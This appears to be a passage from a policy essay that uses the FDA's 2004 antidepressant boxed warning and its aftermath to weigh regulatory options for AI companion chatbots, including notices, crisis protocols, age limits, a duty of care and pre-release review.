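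Precaution is much less useful when both acting and waiting could cause serious harm. In 2004 it was plausible that antidepressants would lead some teenagers to suicide, and also plausible that a warning would do so by discouraging treatment for depression. Regulators face the same problem in deciding whether to restrict a chatbot that someone talks to at night, when nobody else is awake. But some features do little for the user. If a companion chatbot pleads with people not to log off, a regulator could forbid the pleading without proof that it harms them, because users would lose very little even if the pleading turned out to be harmless.

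Critics of precaution, several of whom Casper and colleagues quote, want evidence before governments act. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe mean little because there are no past data to check them against, and that governments should not act on them. The investor Martin Casado would keep existing rules until people understand the *marginal* risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. In a 2024 statement on Stanford RegLab's website, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, since major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

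Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen had industry ties the statement did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but their existence doesn't refute the argument, which is serious. A law affects everyone who benefits from the technology and can outlast the reasons for passing it. If a guess were enough to justify a law, a different guess would be enough to justify the opposite one.

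The boxed warning supports the critics less than it first appears to, even if Khan and colleagues are right that it led to thousands of deaths. By September 2004 the FDA had better evidence that antidepressants caused suicidality than anyone now has about chatbots, but it knew much less about how doctors and parents would react. Demanding more proof of the risk would not have helped it predict their reactions. The 2024 statement also calls for scientific understanding of how to reduce risks successfully, and the antidepressant dispute suggests that this is at least as important as understanding the risks.

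Waiting for evidence also works only if somebody has to produce it. The FDA had its evidence only because Congress had rewarded companies for running trials in children and FDA reviewers had then asked about the suicidal events. A regulator that can't demand evidence from a chatbot company might wait indefinitely and wrongly conclude from the missing data that there is no harm.

Casper and colleagues don't recommend acting on every plausible harm. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing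 evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports on what happens after release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

People on the evidence-first side have reached a similar position. Bommasani was also the first author of a report for California's governor, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It responds to the evidence dilemma by proposing transparency, access for researchers and the reporting of adverse events. Both sides could support most of these measures while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

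This compromise seems the best of the positions, but Casper and colleagues are too confident that process rules do little harm. The boxed warning was much more like a nutrition label than a ban, since it mainly gave doctors information and left them free to prescribe, yet its critics still blame it for a disaster. Casper and colleagues reply to the worry that documentation will lead to stricter laws by saying this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people. But the worry about the box is that people misunderstood the evidence. A table of suicides linked to each chatbot, published without the number of users, could frighten people away from the most popular product simply because more people use it.

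Confidential reports to a regulator and to independent researchers avoid most of this danger, because they deter hardly anyone. In the formula, d is close to zero, so even a small chance of learning something useful justifies them. But a company may be happy to keep filing reports as long as nobody acts on them. In August 2004, when the Columbia results were available, collecting more data would have been an excuse for not acting. A regulator can make such delay harder by announcing at the start which findings would lead it to do more.

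### Irreversible and unprecedented harms

The irreversibility of death is a decisive argument for caution only if the harm from an unnecessary precaution can be undone. If a regulator suspends a chatbot feature that people use to draft emails, and the feature turns out to be harmless, it can restore the feature six months later with little lost. That is a strong reason to act early when the suspected harm is death. But either issuing the antidepressant boxed warning or withholding it could have led to deaths, so giving deaths more weight counts against both choices and doesn't show which is safer. A regulator who wants to cut off a chatbot that suicidal people rely on is in much the same position, and would do better to look for a measure that leaves them with someone to talk to.

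The formula needs a probability, which is hard to estimate for harms without precedent. Casper and colleagues warn against taking comfort from a clean record, noting that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded. They are right that nine successes prove little. Even if every flight had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, there would have been a 39 per cent chance of nine successes in a row.

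Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is hardest to answer when the harm is enormous and nobody has seen it happen. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the cost of a rule that prevents it, the rule is worth adopting whenever the catastrophe's probability is above one in 10,000. Nobody can tell from first principles whether that probability is one in 1,000 or one in a million. A government that refuses to guess and does nothing is still acting as if the probability were below one in 10,000. Governments can justify cheap measures, and measures that would reveal more about the risk, over a wide range of guesses, but the case for an expensive rule depends heavily on whose guess they use.

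A regulator may only be able to guess at the risk of suicide and psychosis among chatbot users today, but it could have an estimate within a few years if it makes companies start keeping the necessary records now.

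## Choosing between a warning, a restriction, a duty and a study

American and European regulators examined many of the same antidepressant trials and agreed that the drugs increased suicidality in children, but they responded differently. American regulators asked doctors to weigh the risk and watch their patients, while regulators in Britain and the European Union advised doctors not to treat depression in under-18s with most of these drugs.

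### Why Europe restricted the drugs

Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines looked at benefits as well as risks when it drew up the 2003 advice. It found no clear evidence that many of the drugs worked in young people, and more self-harm and suicidal thinking on several of them than on placebo, according to *Suicidal behaviour in youths with depression treated with new-generation antidepressants* (Dubicka, Hadley and Roberts, 2006). The committee advised against most SSRIs and venlafaxine, a related antidepressant, but made an exception for Prozac.

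Prozac seems to have been exempted because there was better evidence that it relieved depression in young people, not because it was safer. In Dubicka and colleagues' pooled figures, 5.0 per cent of young people on Prozac had suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide or harmed themselves, compared with 3.7 per cent on placebo, an odds ratio of about 1.4. For citalopram, one of the restricted drugs, the figures were 9.0 and 7.6 per cent, an odds ratio of 1.2. Both estimates are too imprecise to show which drug was safer. After the TADS results, the committee still judged that Prozac's benefits outweighed its risks.

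The European Union took longer. According to the European Medicines Agency's *CHMP meeting on Paroxetine and other SSRIs* (2004), its experts had data from 28 trials with more than 5,000 young patients. They found a consistent increase in suicidal behaviour in the depression trials, a weaker one in the anxiety trials and none in the trials for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In December 2004 they advised doctors generally not to use the drugs in this age group while the investigation continued. The final recommendation the following April (European Medicines Agency, 2005) made an exception for approved uses, which were obsessive compulsive disorder for some of the drugs and ADHD for one, but not depression.

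The European agency still accepted that a doctor might sometimes decide that a particular child needed one of the drugs for depression, and asked for careful monitoring in such cases. The American box did much the same, but the two measures set different defaults. An American doctor had to balance the risk against the clinical need, while a European doctor needed a reason to prescribe at all. A default against prescribing is easier for a busy doctor to follow than an instruction to balance risk and need, but it makes a child who would have responded to the drug less likely to get it.

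The FDA and the British committee disagreed mostly about what to assume when trials fail to show a benefit. The FDA had avoided a contraindication for the sake of patients who could benefit, while the British committee was less willing to assume that such patients existed. A regulator therefore needs evidence about benefits as well as harms before imposing a restriction.

### The epilepsy drugs

In 2008 the FDA faced a similar choice about epilepsy drugs, which doctors also prescribe for bipolar disorder, migraine and nerve pain. Its staff pooled 199 placebo-controlled trials of 11 drugs, with 27,863 patients on a drug and 16,029 on placebo. Psychiatric News reported that 0.37 per cent of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 0.22 per cent on placebo, an odds ratio of 1.80. *FDA Orders Suicide Risk Warning on Epilepsy Drug Labels* (Psychiatric News, 2009)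 gave 0.43 and 0.24 per cent. The second pair fits the FDA's summary of one extra case for every 530 patients treated, and probably adjusts for differences between the trials.

Twenty of the 21 advisers accepted that the epilepsy drugs in the analysis raised the risk of suicidality. The advisers also agreed, by 15 votes to 5, to apply the finding to epilepsy drugs outside it. Some worried that a warning on the newer drugs alone would push doctors towards older ones, which nobody had shown to be safer. But the advisers voted 14 to 4, with 3 abstentions, against the FDA's proposed boxed warning. They preferred an ordinary warning and, by 17 votes to 4, a leaflet for patients with every prescription, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA Panels Reject Boxed Warning on Suicidality Risk for Epilepsy Drugs*. The FDA followed their advice in December.

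The advisers feared that a boxed warning would frighten people into stopping treatment. Someone with epilepsy who stops suddenly can have a fatal seizure, and psychiatrists testified that bipolar patients have a substantial risk of suicide without adequate treatment. Laurence Greenhill, president of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, reminded the meeting that the boxed warning on antidepressants had already changed prescribing.

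Epilepsy drugs got the milder measure even though the evidence of cause was no weaker than for antidepressants in children. The relative risk was almost the same, 1.80 against 1.95, and it came from nearly ten times as many patients. But the risk difference was only 1.9 per 1,000, compared with about 20 per 1,000 for the antidepressants. If a boxed warning led 50 of every 1,000 patients to stop taking an epilepsy drug, it would prevent about 0.1 suicidal events and leave 50 people without treatment. If the same number stopped taking antidepressants, it would prevent about one. The FDA could therefore reasonably require a boxed warning for antidepressants and not for epilepsy drugs.

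Critics on both sides were dissatisfied. The American Epilepsy Society questioned the FDA's methods and thought that talk of a twofold increase would confuse patients and some doctors. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, criticized the unboxed warning as too weak, pointing out that among people taking the drugs for epilepsy the risk was 3.5 times as high as on placebo. The drugs' labels put the rates at 3.4 per 1,000 patients on the drugs and 1.0 per 1,000 on placebo. The extra 2.4 per 1,000 seems small compared with the danger of untreated epilepsy. A better objection is that the advisers had no direct evidence that a box would make people stop their drugs when an ordinary warning would not.

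### Moving the words out of the box

Khan and colleagues make the same assumption in proposing to remove the antidepressant box. They would put any necessary information about the risk in the label's "Warnings and Precautions" section, where the epilepsy warning is.

They attribute the box's harm mainly to doctors' fear of being sued. They write that almost every suicide or act of self-harm caused by a treatment leads to a malpractice suit in the United States. In court, the boxed warning can be used against a doctor who prescribed an antidepressant and to defend one who didn't. They think doctors therefore stopped diagnosing major depression, because the diagnosis would have obliged them to consider the drugs.

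Stone and colleagues reply that moving the warning from the box to Section 5 of the label would not solve this problem, because plaintiffs' lawyers can read either one just as easily. They add that no published evidence shows that a warning has less clinical or legal weight in Section 5. But they also want to keep the box because its prominence makes a doctor more likely to suspect the drug when a patient gets worse.

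Both sides want the box to have one effect without the other. If prominence makes more doctors notice the warning, it probably makes more of them nervous about prescribing too. If it has no effect on doctors, moving the text would neither reduce undertreatment nor endanger patients. Stone and colleagues could reply that nervous doctors already know about the risk from other sources, so the box mainly informs doctors who would otherwise miss it. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it, and the lack of published evidence about placement helps their side no more than Khan's.

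Wording may matter as much as placement. The 2006 box on Wellbutrin, which Khan and colleagues reproduce, included the rates of suicidality in the trials and the fact that no suicides had occurred. The short version from 2013 has one line about the higher risk and another about monitoring patients, and refers doctors to the full text for the rest. A doctor who reads only the short version learns that there is a danger but not how large it is. The FDA could put the numbers back without deciding whether to keep the box.

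### Notices and crisis protocols for chatbots

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI needs a warning label before it's too late* calls for a "black box warning" on AI, modeled on the one for antidepressants. Every AI product would have to warn about confident falsehoods, scams, deepfakes and compliance with harmful requests. The FDA's antidepressant warning was much narrower. It named one risk in one age group and described what families should watch for. A label that covers everything from fake citations to suicide doesn't give a worried parent any specific action to take.

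The first state laws are more modest. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and covers users of all ages. The operator must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires such a notice when a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

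These notices need almost no evidence of harm, because they are true whatever the chatbot does to anyone's health. They also seem poorly targeted. Many people who confide in a chatbot already know what it is. A teenager who has six 40-minute conversations a day may never see the three-hour reminder, and one who gave a false date of birth would not count as a known minor. None of this shows whether the reminders help the people who do see them.

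Both states also require a crisis protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include a referral to a crisis service. This is the easiest measure to justify because a regulator doesn't have to establish what caused the crisis first. A suicidal person needs help whether the chatbot caused the crisis, relieved it or had nothing to do with it.

A protocol can fail in two ways. The software may recognise "I want to kill myself" but miss a 15-year-old's remark that everyone would be better off soon, or it may give the referral and then continue a conversation that makes things worse. In the Raine case, OpenAI said that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, so a company could repeatedly comply with a referral rule and the user could still die. A stronger rule would cover what the chatbot does after the referral, for example by requiring it to offer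 a human counsellor and stop any role-play.

Another option is to forbid particular behaviour. A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Encouraging a child to self-harm has no benefit, so this rule needs little proof either. But a company might comply by training its chatbot to avoid the whole subject, and the chatbot would then refuse to talk to a child who wants to discuss self-harm.

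### Keeping minors away from companion chatbots

An age limit is closer to Europe's restriction on antidepressants. Character.AI adopted one voluntarily. On 29 October 2025, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day at first, and then to less. They could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. The company also introduced software to estimate users' ages. The change took four weeks and required no agreement about what had caused Sewell Setzer's death, but because it was voluntary, the company can reverse it whenever it wants.

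The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley and colleagues introduced the day before that announcement, would make the limit compulsory. It would ban companies from giving anyone under 18 access to an AI companion, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. The bill would also criminalize offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it solicits minors to kill or harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May.

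The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025). The original bill required age checks for every chatbot and a reminder every 30 minutes that the user was talking to a machine. The amended bill requires age checks only for companion chatbots and the reminder only at the start of a conversation. Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates still considered its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

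The objection to the senators' definition of a companion has some merit. The definition covers a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". ChatGPT might therefore count as a companion when a girl tells it about her parents' divorce but not when she asks about photosynthesis. A cautious company could bar minors entirely or have the chatbot change the subject whenever they mention a feeling. Either would restrict minors more than the senators seem to intend.

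Companies also lobby over definitions. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to have state laws written to exempt some of their key products. If lawmakers exempt general-purpose chatbots, the law will not cover ChatGPT, the product in most of the recent lawsuits.

The GUARD Act also makes no provision for people who already depend on an AI companion. On the day it took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. When the European Medicines Agency restricted antidepressants, it told families not to stop treatment without asking the doctor, and to reduce the dose over weeks or months if they did stop. Nobody has shown that losing a chatbot is dangerous as stopping paroxetine can be. Still, the users at greatest risk are probably the most attached, and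 Character.AI's shrinking daily limit was a more careful way to withdraw access.

The encouraging trials of companion chatbots were in adults, so the benefits to under-18s are as uncertain as those of most antidepressants were in 2003. A regulator who shares the British committee's attitude could set an age limit on that basis. But the committee also had randomised evidence of harm, and it could leave Prozac available. An age limit on companion chatbots would be much easier to defend if there were a similar alternative, such as a supervised chatbot that had done well in trials with teenagers.

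Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes both bans for minors and age checks for all users. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would set it once on a child's phone or computer, and the device would signal to every app that the user is a minor, so chatbot companies would not have to collect identity documents. This is better for privacy, but the flag does nothing for a child whose parents don't set it, and those parents may be the least likely to notice that something is wrong.

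### A duty to take care

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm without specifying what they are. It suits a product that changes every few months, because lawmakers don't have to predict which feature will cause harm next.

Congress is divided over whether to impose a duty of care on technology companies. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, and a Senate committee approved its own in August. The House version left out the Senate's requirement that technology companies "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. The Senate package would also require AI companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that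 would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies in general and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A legislature can impose a duty of care without knowing whether chatbots cause suicide, but when a family sues, the court will usually have to decide whether the company's carelessness caused their child's death. A regulator avoids most of this difficulty if it can fine a company for careless design without proving an injury.

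Khan and colleagues say the boxed warning exposed doctors to lawsuits without giving them specific guidance they could use in their defence. The same complaint applies here. A chatbot company that could be sued but had no such guidance might decide that the safest reply to a sad teenager is just a telephone number. The regulator could reduce this danger by publishing standards for handling such conversations and protecting companies that meet them.

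### Review before release

The FDA already reviews medical devices, including software. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed devices that use generative AI to treat mental illness, none of which the agency had authorised at the time. The advisers considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then versions for children or for use without a prescription.

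Under device review, a company has to show that its product works and is acceptably safe. But software generally counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A company needs the FDA's permission to offer a chatbot for treating depression, but may not need it for a general-purpose chatbot, even if depressed people talk to it every night. Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose maker had tried to work with the FDA, closed in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the agency's requirements. Device review could make users less safe if careful developers leave and people confide in unreviewed products instead.

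Under three federal proposals, the government would review the most advanced models regardless of their stated purpose. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three was law on 4 December 2026, and any bill this Congress does not pass before the next one meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

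These bills mainly address catastrophes and loss of control, and they would be a poor way to find out whether chatbots cause suicide. Before release, evaluators can check whether a model describes suicide methods or agrees with a delusion, but they can't observe what six months of conversation does to a lonely 16-year-old. Drug approval has the same weakness. The FDA approved paroxetine for adults in 1992, and its reviewers noticed the problem in children about ten years later.

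The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits a case where an agent breaks into a health service's computers, but a user harmed by his own conversations may not count as a third party. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is delay, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but such orders are poorly suited to a harm that takes years to show up in the statistics.

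### Ordering a study

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a drug's maker to run a study after approval. In 2016, after one large trial, it removed a psychiatric warning from Wellbutrin's box, though not the one about antidepressants and suicidality. The GUARD Act includes no similar power to order studies. It would cut off millions of minors from companion chatbots without requiring anyone to record how they were doing before or afterwards.

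A study doesn't restrict anyone's use, so a regulator needs only a plausible signal of harm to order one. But a study alone leaves people exposed while it runs, so it makes more sense alongside a crisis protocol than in place of one.

The table compares the measures. The evidence column refers to evidence that the product causes harm, unless it says otherwise.

| Measure | Evidence it needs | How easy it is to reverse | Who must act on it | Likely failure |
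|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory study | A plausible signal | Easy | The company and outside researchers | It becomes an excuse for delay |
| Crisis protocol | None | Easy | The company | The software misses veiled distress, or the conversation carries on unchanged |
| Ban on one harmful behaviour | Little, if the behaviour has no benefit | Easy | The company | The chatbot avoids the whole subject |
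| Notice or break reminder | None, if it only states facts | Easy | The user | The user ignores it or never sees it |
| Boxed warning | Reasonable evidence, and a risk difference large enough to matter | Easy on the label, slow in people's minds | Doctors and families | Patients lose treatment and nobody monitors the rest |
| Advice against use in one group | Good evidence of harm, and weak evidence of benefit | Moderate | Doctors | Patients who would have benefited go without |
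| Age limit on companions | The same, plus a safer alternative if possible | Hard for users who have lost a companion | The company | Minors lie about their age or move to another product |
| Duty of care | Little to pass the law, but often strong proof in each lawsuit | Hard once courts have interpreted it | The company, then the courts | Companies refuse to discuss anything risky |
| Medical device review | Little, but the company must show benefit and safety | Moderate | The company and the FDA | General-purpose chatbots escape it |
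| Approval before release | Little for a catastrophe, strong for a common and modest harm | Hard | The regulator's evaluators | Tests miss harms that develop over months |

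## Predicting how people will react to a warning

Supporters of the boxed warning hoped it would lead to closer monitoring and fewer suicidal events. Critics feared it would frighten parents and make doctors worry about lawsuits, so that fewer patients would be diagnosed and treated. A warning can have both effects, and the FDA had little evidence about the size of either.

In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 studies of what followed the warnings and kept the 11 that met their standards for reducing bias. These 11 looked for abrupt changes in a trend. The usual method is an interrupted time series, which compares an outcome after a policy with the continuation of its earlier trend. The reviewers concluded that treatment fell, that monitoring did not improve, and that poisonings and suicides then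 rose. Healio's *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024) quotes them as writing that the warnings may have ended up "frightening both physicians and youth".

### Monitoring

Only one of the 11 studies measured monitoring. It is evidently *Frequency of Provider Contact After FDA Advisory on Risk of Pediatric Suicidality*, which used insurance claims to follow 27,370 children and 193,151 adults who had started an antidepressant for a new episode of depression. The FDA recommended a visit every week for the first month, every two weeks in the second month, and one at twelve weeks, seven in all. Fewer than 5 per cent of patients had that many before the October 2003 advisory, and the share did not change afterwards.

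This is weaker evidence about the boxed warning than it seems. The FDA published the seven-visit schedule only in 2005, in a leaflet for families that accompanied the box, and the study included nobody diagnosed after March 2005. It therefore measured nearly all the doctors against a schedule that did not exist yet. The study actually tests the effect of the vaguer 2003 advice to provide "close supervision".

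A looser standard, three contacts in twelve weeks, is more informative. About 60 per cent of children met it before the advisory, and that share didn't rise either, despite 17 months of publicity. So the early warnings probably didn't bring patients to the clinic more often. The FDA had also asked for parents to watch their children more carefully at home, but insurance claims can't show whether they did.

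Soumerai and colleagues acknowledge that one study is limited evidence, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Increase in Suicidality Associated With FDA Black Box Warning Implementation*. They add that in another study depression visits fell by almost half in the three years after the boxed warning, and infer that monitoring probably fell too. That doesn't follow, because if half as many children are in treatment, visits will fall by about half even if doctors monitor each child as closely as before.

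Seven visits may never have been realistic. *Frequency of Provider Contact* notes that clinics had struggled for two decades to add even one or two follow-up visits for newly diagnosed patients.

### Diagnosis and prescribing

The evidence that treatment fell is much stronger. MDedge's *FDA Antidepressant Warnings Tied to Increase in Suicidality* reports that four studies with more than 12 million patients found drops of 20 to 45 per cent in depression visits and diagnoses, and seven studies found drops of 20 to 50 per cent in antidepressant use. The Hospitalist reports a drop of 20 to 40 per cent for visits alone.

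Such a drop can be measured from the earlier level or from a projected trend, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose visits to a clinic have been growing by 10 a year and have reached 100 when a warning comes out. If they stay at 100 for three years, they haven't fallen, but they are 23 per cent below the projected 130. The projection is the right baseline if visits would have kept growing without the warning, which nobody can check.

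Two studies by the same researchers used the same insurance claims and compared their results with a projection. *Decline in Treatment of Pediatric Depression After FDA Advisory* covered 65,349 children, and *Spillover Effects on Treatment of Adult Depression in Primary Care* covered 400,111 adults. The SSRI rows show the share of newly diagnosed episodes in which the patient filled a prescription within 30 days.

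| Measure | Projected for 2005 | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses per 1,000 boys | 3.8 | 2.3 | 39% |
| New diagnoses per 1,000 girls | 6.0 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Children filling an SSRI prescription | 67% | 28% | 58% |
| Diagnoses per 1,000 men | 8.0 | 5.8 | 28% |
| Diagnoses per 1,000 women | 17.4 | 12.4 | 29% |
| Adults filling an SSRI prescription | 53% | 22% | 58% |

For children, the falls are similar whether measured against the projection or against the earlier level. Diagnoses rose from 3 per 1,000 in 1999 to 5 in 2004, then dropped back to about 3, roughly 40 per cent below the 2004 level. The share filling an SSRI prescription had averaged 59 per cent before the advisory and fell by about half on either comparison.

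Other studies found much smaller falls. Spielmans and colleagues describe Kafali and colleagues' analysis of a national survey, in which the share of all children taking an antidepressant fell from about 2.25 to 1.75 per cent, a relative drop of 22 per cent. This fall is probably smaller partly because the figures include children who were already taking the drugs, and a family that has seen a drug work has less reason to fear it.

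Changes of this kind amount to less than one percentage point, as critics of the Soumerai side point out. But the United States has about 53 million children aged 5 to 17, so half a percentage point is about 265,000 children.

It matters which children went without antidepressants. Kafali and colleagues found no fall in use among children whose parents rated them as severely impaired. Valluri and colleagues, whose study Spielmans and colleagues also describe, followed 40,309 newly diagnosed young people. Antidepressant use fell from 42 to 35 per cent overall, but not significantly among those with major depression. If these findings are right, the warnings mostly deterred the patients with the least to gain, as supporters of the warnings had hoped.

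I would be less confident of this than Spielmans and colleagues are.

A survey contains few severely impaired children, so it could easily miss a modest fall among them. Valluri's study also left out anyone who was never diagnosed, and diagnoses were falling.

Primary care doctors pulled back most, as Daniel Pine had predicted at the 2004 meeting. By September 2005, paediatricians' share of childhood depression diagnoses was 32 per cent lower than projected, as was that of other primary care doctors. Psychiatrists' share was 19 per cent higher than projected, but that did not make up the difference. The claims data show that a family didn't fill a prescription, but not whether the parents were frightened, the doctor feared a lawsuit or nobody thought the drug was needed.

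### Spillover and psychotherapy

Soumerai and colleagues call the fall among adults spillover, meaning an effect on people the warning was not aimed at. The term is only partly fair, because in March 2004 the FDA had asked for a warning that recommended close observation of patients of all ages. But the agency had no evidence then that the drugs were dangerous for a 45-year-old, and adult treatment still fell sharply. The adult diagnosis rate was also still below its 2004 level in mid-2007, when the extended data from the two insurance-claims studies ended.

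The table shows that SSRI prescriptions for new cases fell 58 per cent short of the projection in both children and adults. This makes it harder to attribute the shortfall to the warning about children. The publicity may have frightened everyone equally, but we would also expect an equal fall if something unrelated to children had reduced prescribing at all ages.

Losing a prescription matters less if the patient gets psychotherapy instead. Valluri and colleagues found that the share of newly diagnosed young people receiving therapy rose from 64 to 67 per cent, and the share receiving therapy without drugs rose from 37 to 44 per cent. *Decline in Treatment of Pediatric Depression* found no significant change in the trend, although 40 per cent of patients had therapy, more than projected. Therapy among adults had shown no compensating rise by 2005, but a later follow-up by the same researchers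 found one.

These percentages cover only children with a diagnosis, and fewer children were being diagnosed. Suppose diagnoses fell from 5 to 3 per 1,000 children, as in the insurance claims, while the share getting therapy rose from 64 to 67 per cent. The number of children in therapy would still have fallen from 3.2 to 2.0 per 1,000. Therapy may have replaced drugs for some children who were diagnosed, but it can't have helped those who no longer were.

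### Publicity, patents and promotion

Stone and colleagues doubt that the boxed warning caused the fall in prescribing. The *Panorama* films, the news coverage and the lawsuits all came before it, and any of them could have alarmed doctors. They also note that in 2005 prescribing fell in every age group up to 54. Popular brands were losing their patents, and manufacturers cut their spending on promotion by about 35 per cent, or $800 million, between 2004 and 2006. They aimed more of the remaining promotion at older patients, who were about to get drug coverage under Medicare, and prescribing to people over 55 rose.

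A cut in drug companies' promotion explains the age pattern well and fits the equal falls in children and adults. It explains an abrupt drop in diagnoses less well, although advertising does prompt some people to see a doctor. The companies may also have cut promotion because of the warning, which would make the cut one of the warning's effects rather than a rival explanation. Soumerai and colleagues considered social media, the opioid epidemic and the 2008 recession as other explanations for their findings, but none of these could explain a fall in prescribing in 2004 or 2005.

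The timing doesn't identify a single cause either. *Decline in Treatment of Pediatric Depression* dates the change to October 2003, a date the researchers chose partly by looking at the graphs. Patient Care's *Antidepressant black box warnings alter pediatric prescribing* reports pharmacy data covering over half of American retail prescriptions. In those data, antidepressant prescriptions for under-18s kept growing until the FDA's hearing in February 2004, then fell by about 4 per cent a month, though the confidence interval just included no change. Stone and colleagues put the fall in 2005.

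According to the first two accounts, much of the reaction came before any label carried a boxed warning. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) attributes the fall in antidepressant use to the warnings and the media coverage together. The evidence probably can't separate their effects, so nobody knows whether an ordinary warning with the same media coverage would have had a smaller effect.

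### The recovery, and other countries

Stone and colleagues report that antidepressant prescribing to young Americans fell by 20 per cent between early 2005 and the end of 2007, began to rise in 2008 and was back at its 2004 level in 2011. In Kafali's survey, it had recovered by 2009. Between 2016 and 2022, prescriptions for 12- to 17-year-olds rose by another 43 per cent while the boxed warning was still on the label. Soumerai and colleagues call the reductions sustained, which can be consistent with this recovery, because prescribing could return to its old level by 2011 and still be well below the level it would have reached had the 1990s trend continued.

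British regulators told doctors which drugs to avoid, and doctors largely complied. *Trends in Depression and Antidepressant Prescribing in Children and Adolescents* (Wijlaars, Nazareth and Petersen, 2012) examined the family doctors' records of 1.5 million children. New SSRI prescriptions fell from 3.2 per 1,000 children a year in 2002 to 1.7 in 2005, then rose to 2.7 by 2009. Paroxetine prescribing almost stopped, while prescribing of Prozac, which the regulators had exempted, held steady.

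Diagnoses of depression in these records fell from 3.0 to 2.0 per 1,000 and stayed there, but recorded symptoms of depression rose from 1.0 per 1,000 in 1995 to 4.7 in 2009. Some doctors were probably writing "feeling depressed" where they would once have written "depression". If American doctors did the same, part of the fall in American diagnoses was a change in wording.

Hernandez, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2012), in *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings*, compared Dutch and British sales with two periods of heavy press coverage. Growth slowed around those periods, but over the decade SSRI use doubled in Britain and rose by two-thirds in the Netherlands. Most of those users were adults, so the totals could hide a large fall among children. Dutch adolescents did largely stop taking paroxetine, while their use of other SSRIs such as citalopram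 grew. (One of the researchers worked for GlaxoSmithKline, which makes paroxetine.)

Japan added a warning about young people to the precautions on antidepressant labels in October 2007. Ogino and Schmidt (2020), in *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, expected prescribing to fall among 10- to 24-year-olds. Average prescribing rose in that group, by about 20 per cent among males, and fell only among adult men. The rise may have had little to do with the label. The insurance database grew more than fivefold over the period, and the average age of the young group rose from 12.9 to 16.9, which matters because older teenagers are more likely to take antidepressants.

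### Reminders, labels and notices on AI

People react to AI warnings in similarly uneven ways. In an experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as much as experienced staff when customers were not told what it was. When it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. But those customers were learning something new. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year already knows what it is, so a reminder every three hours is unlikely to affect them in the same way.

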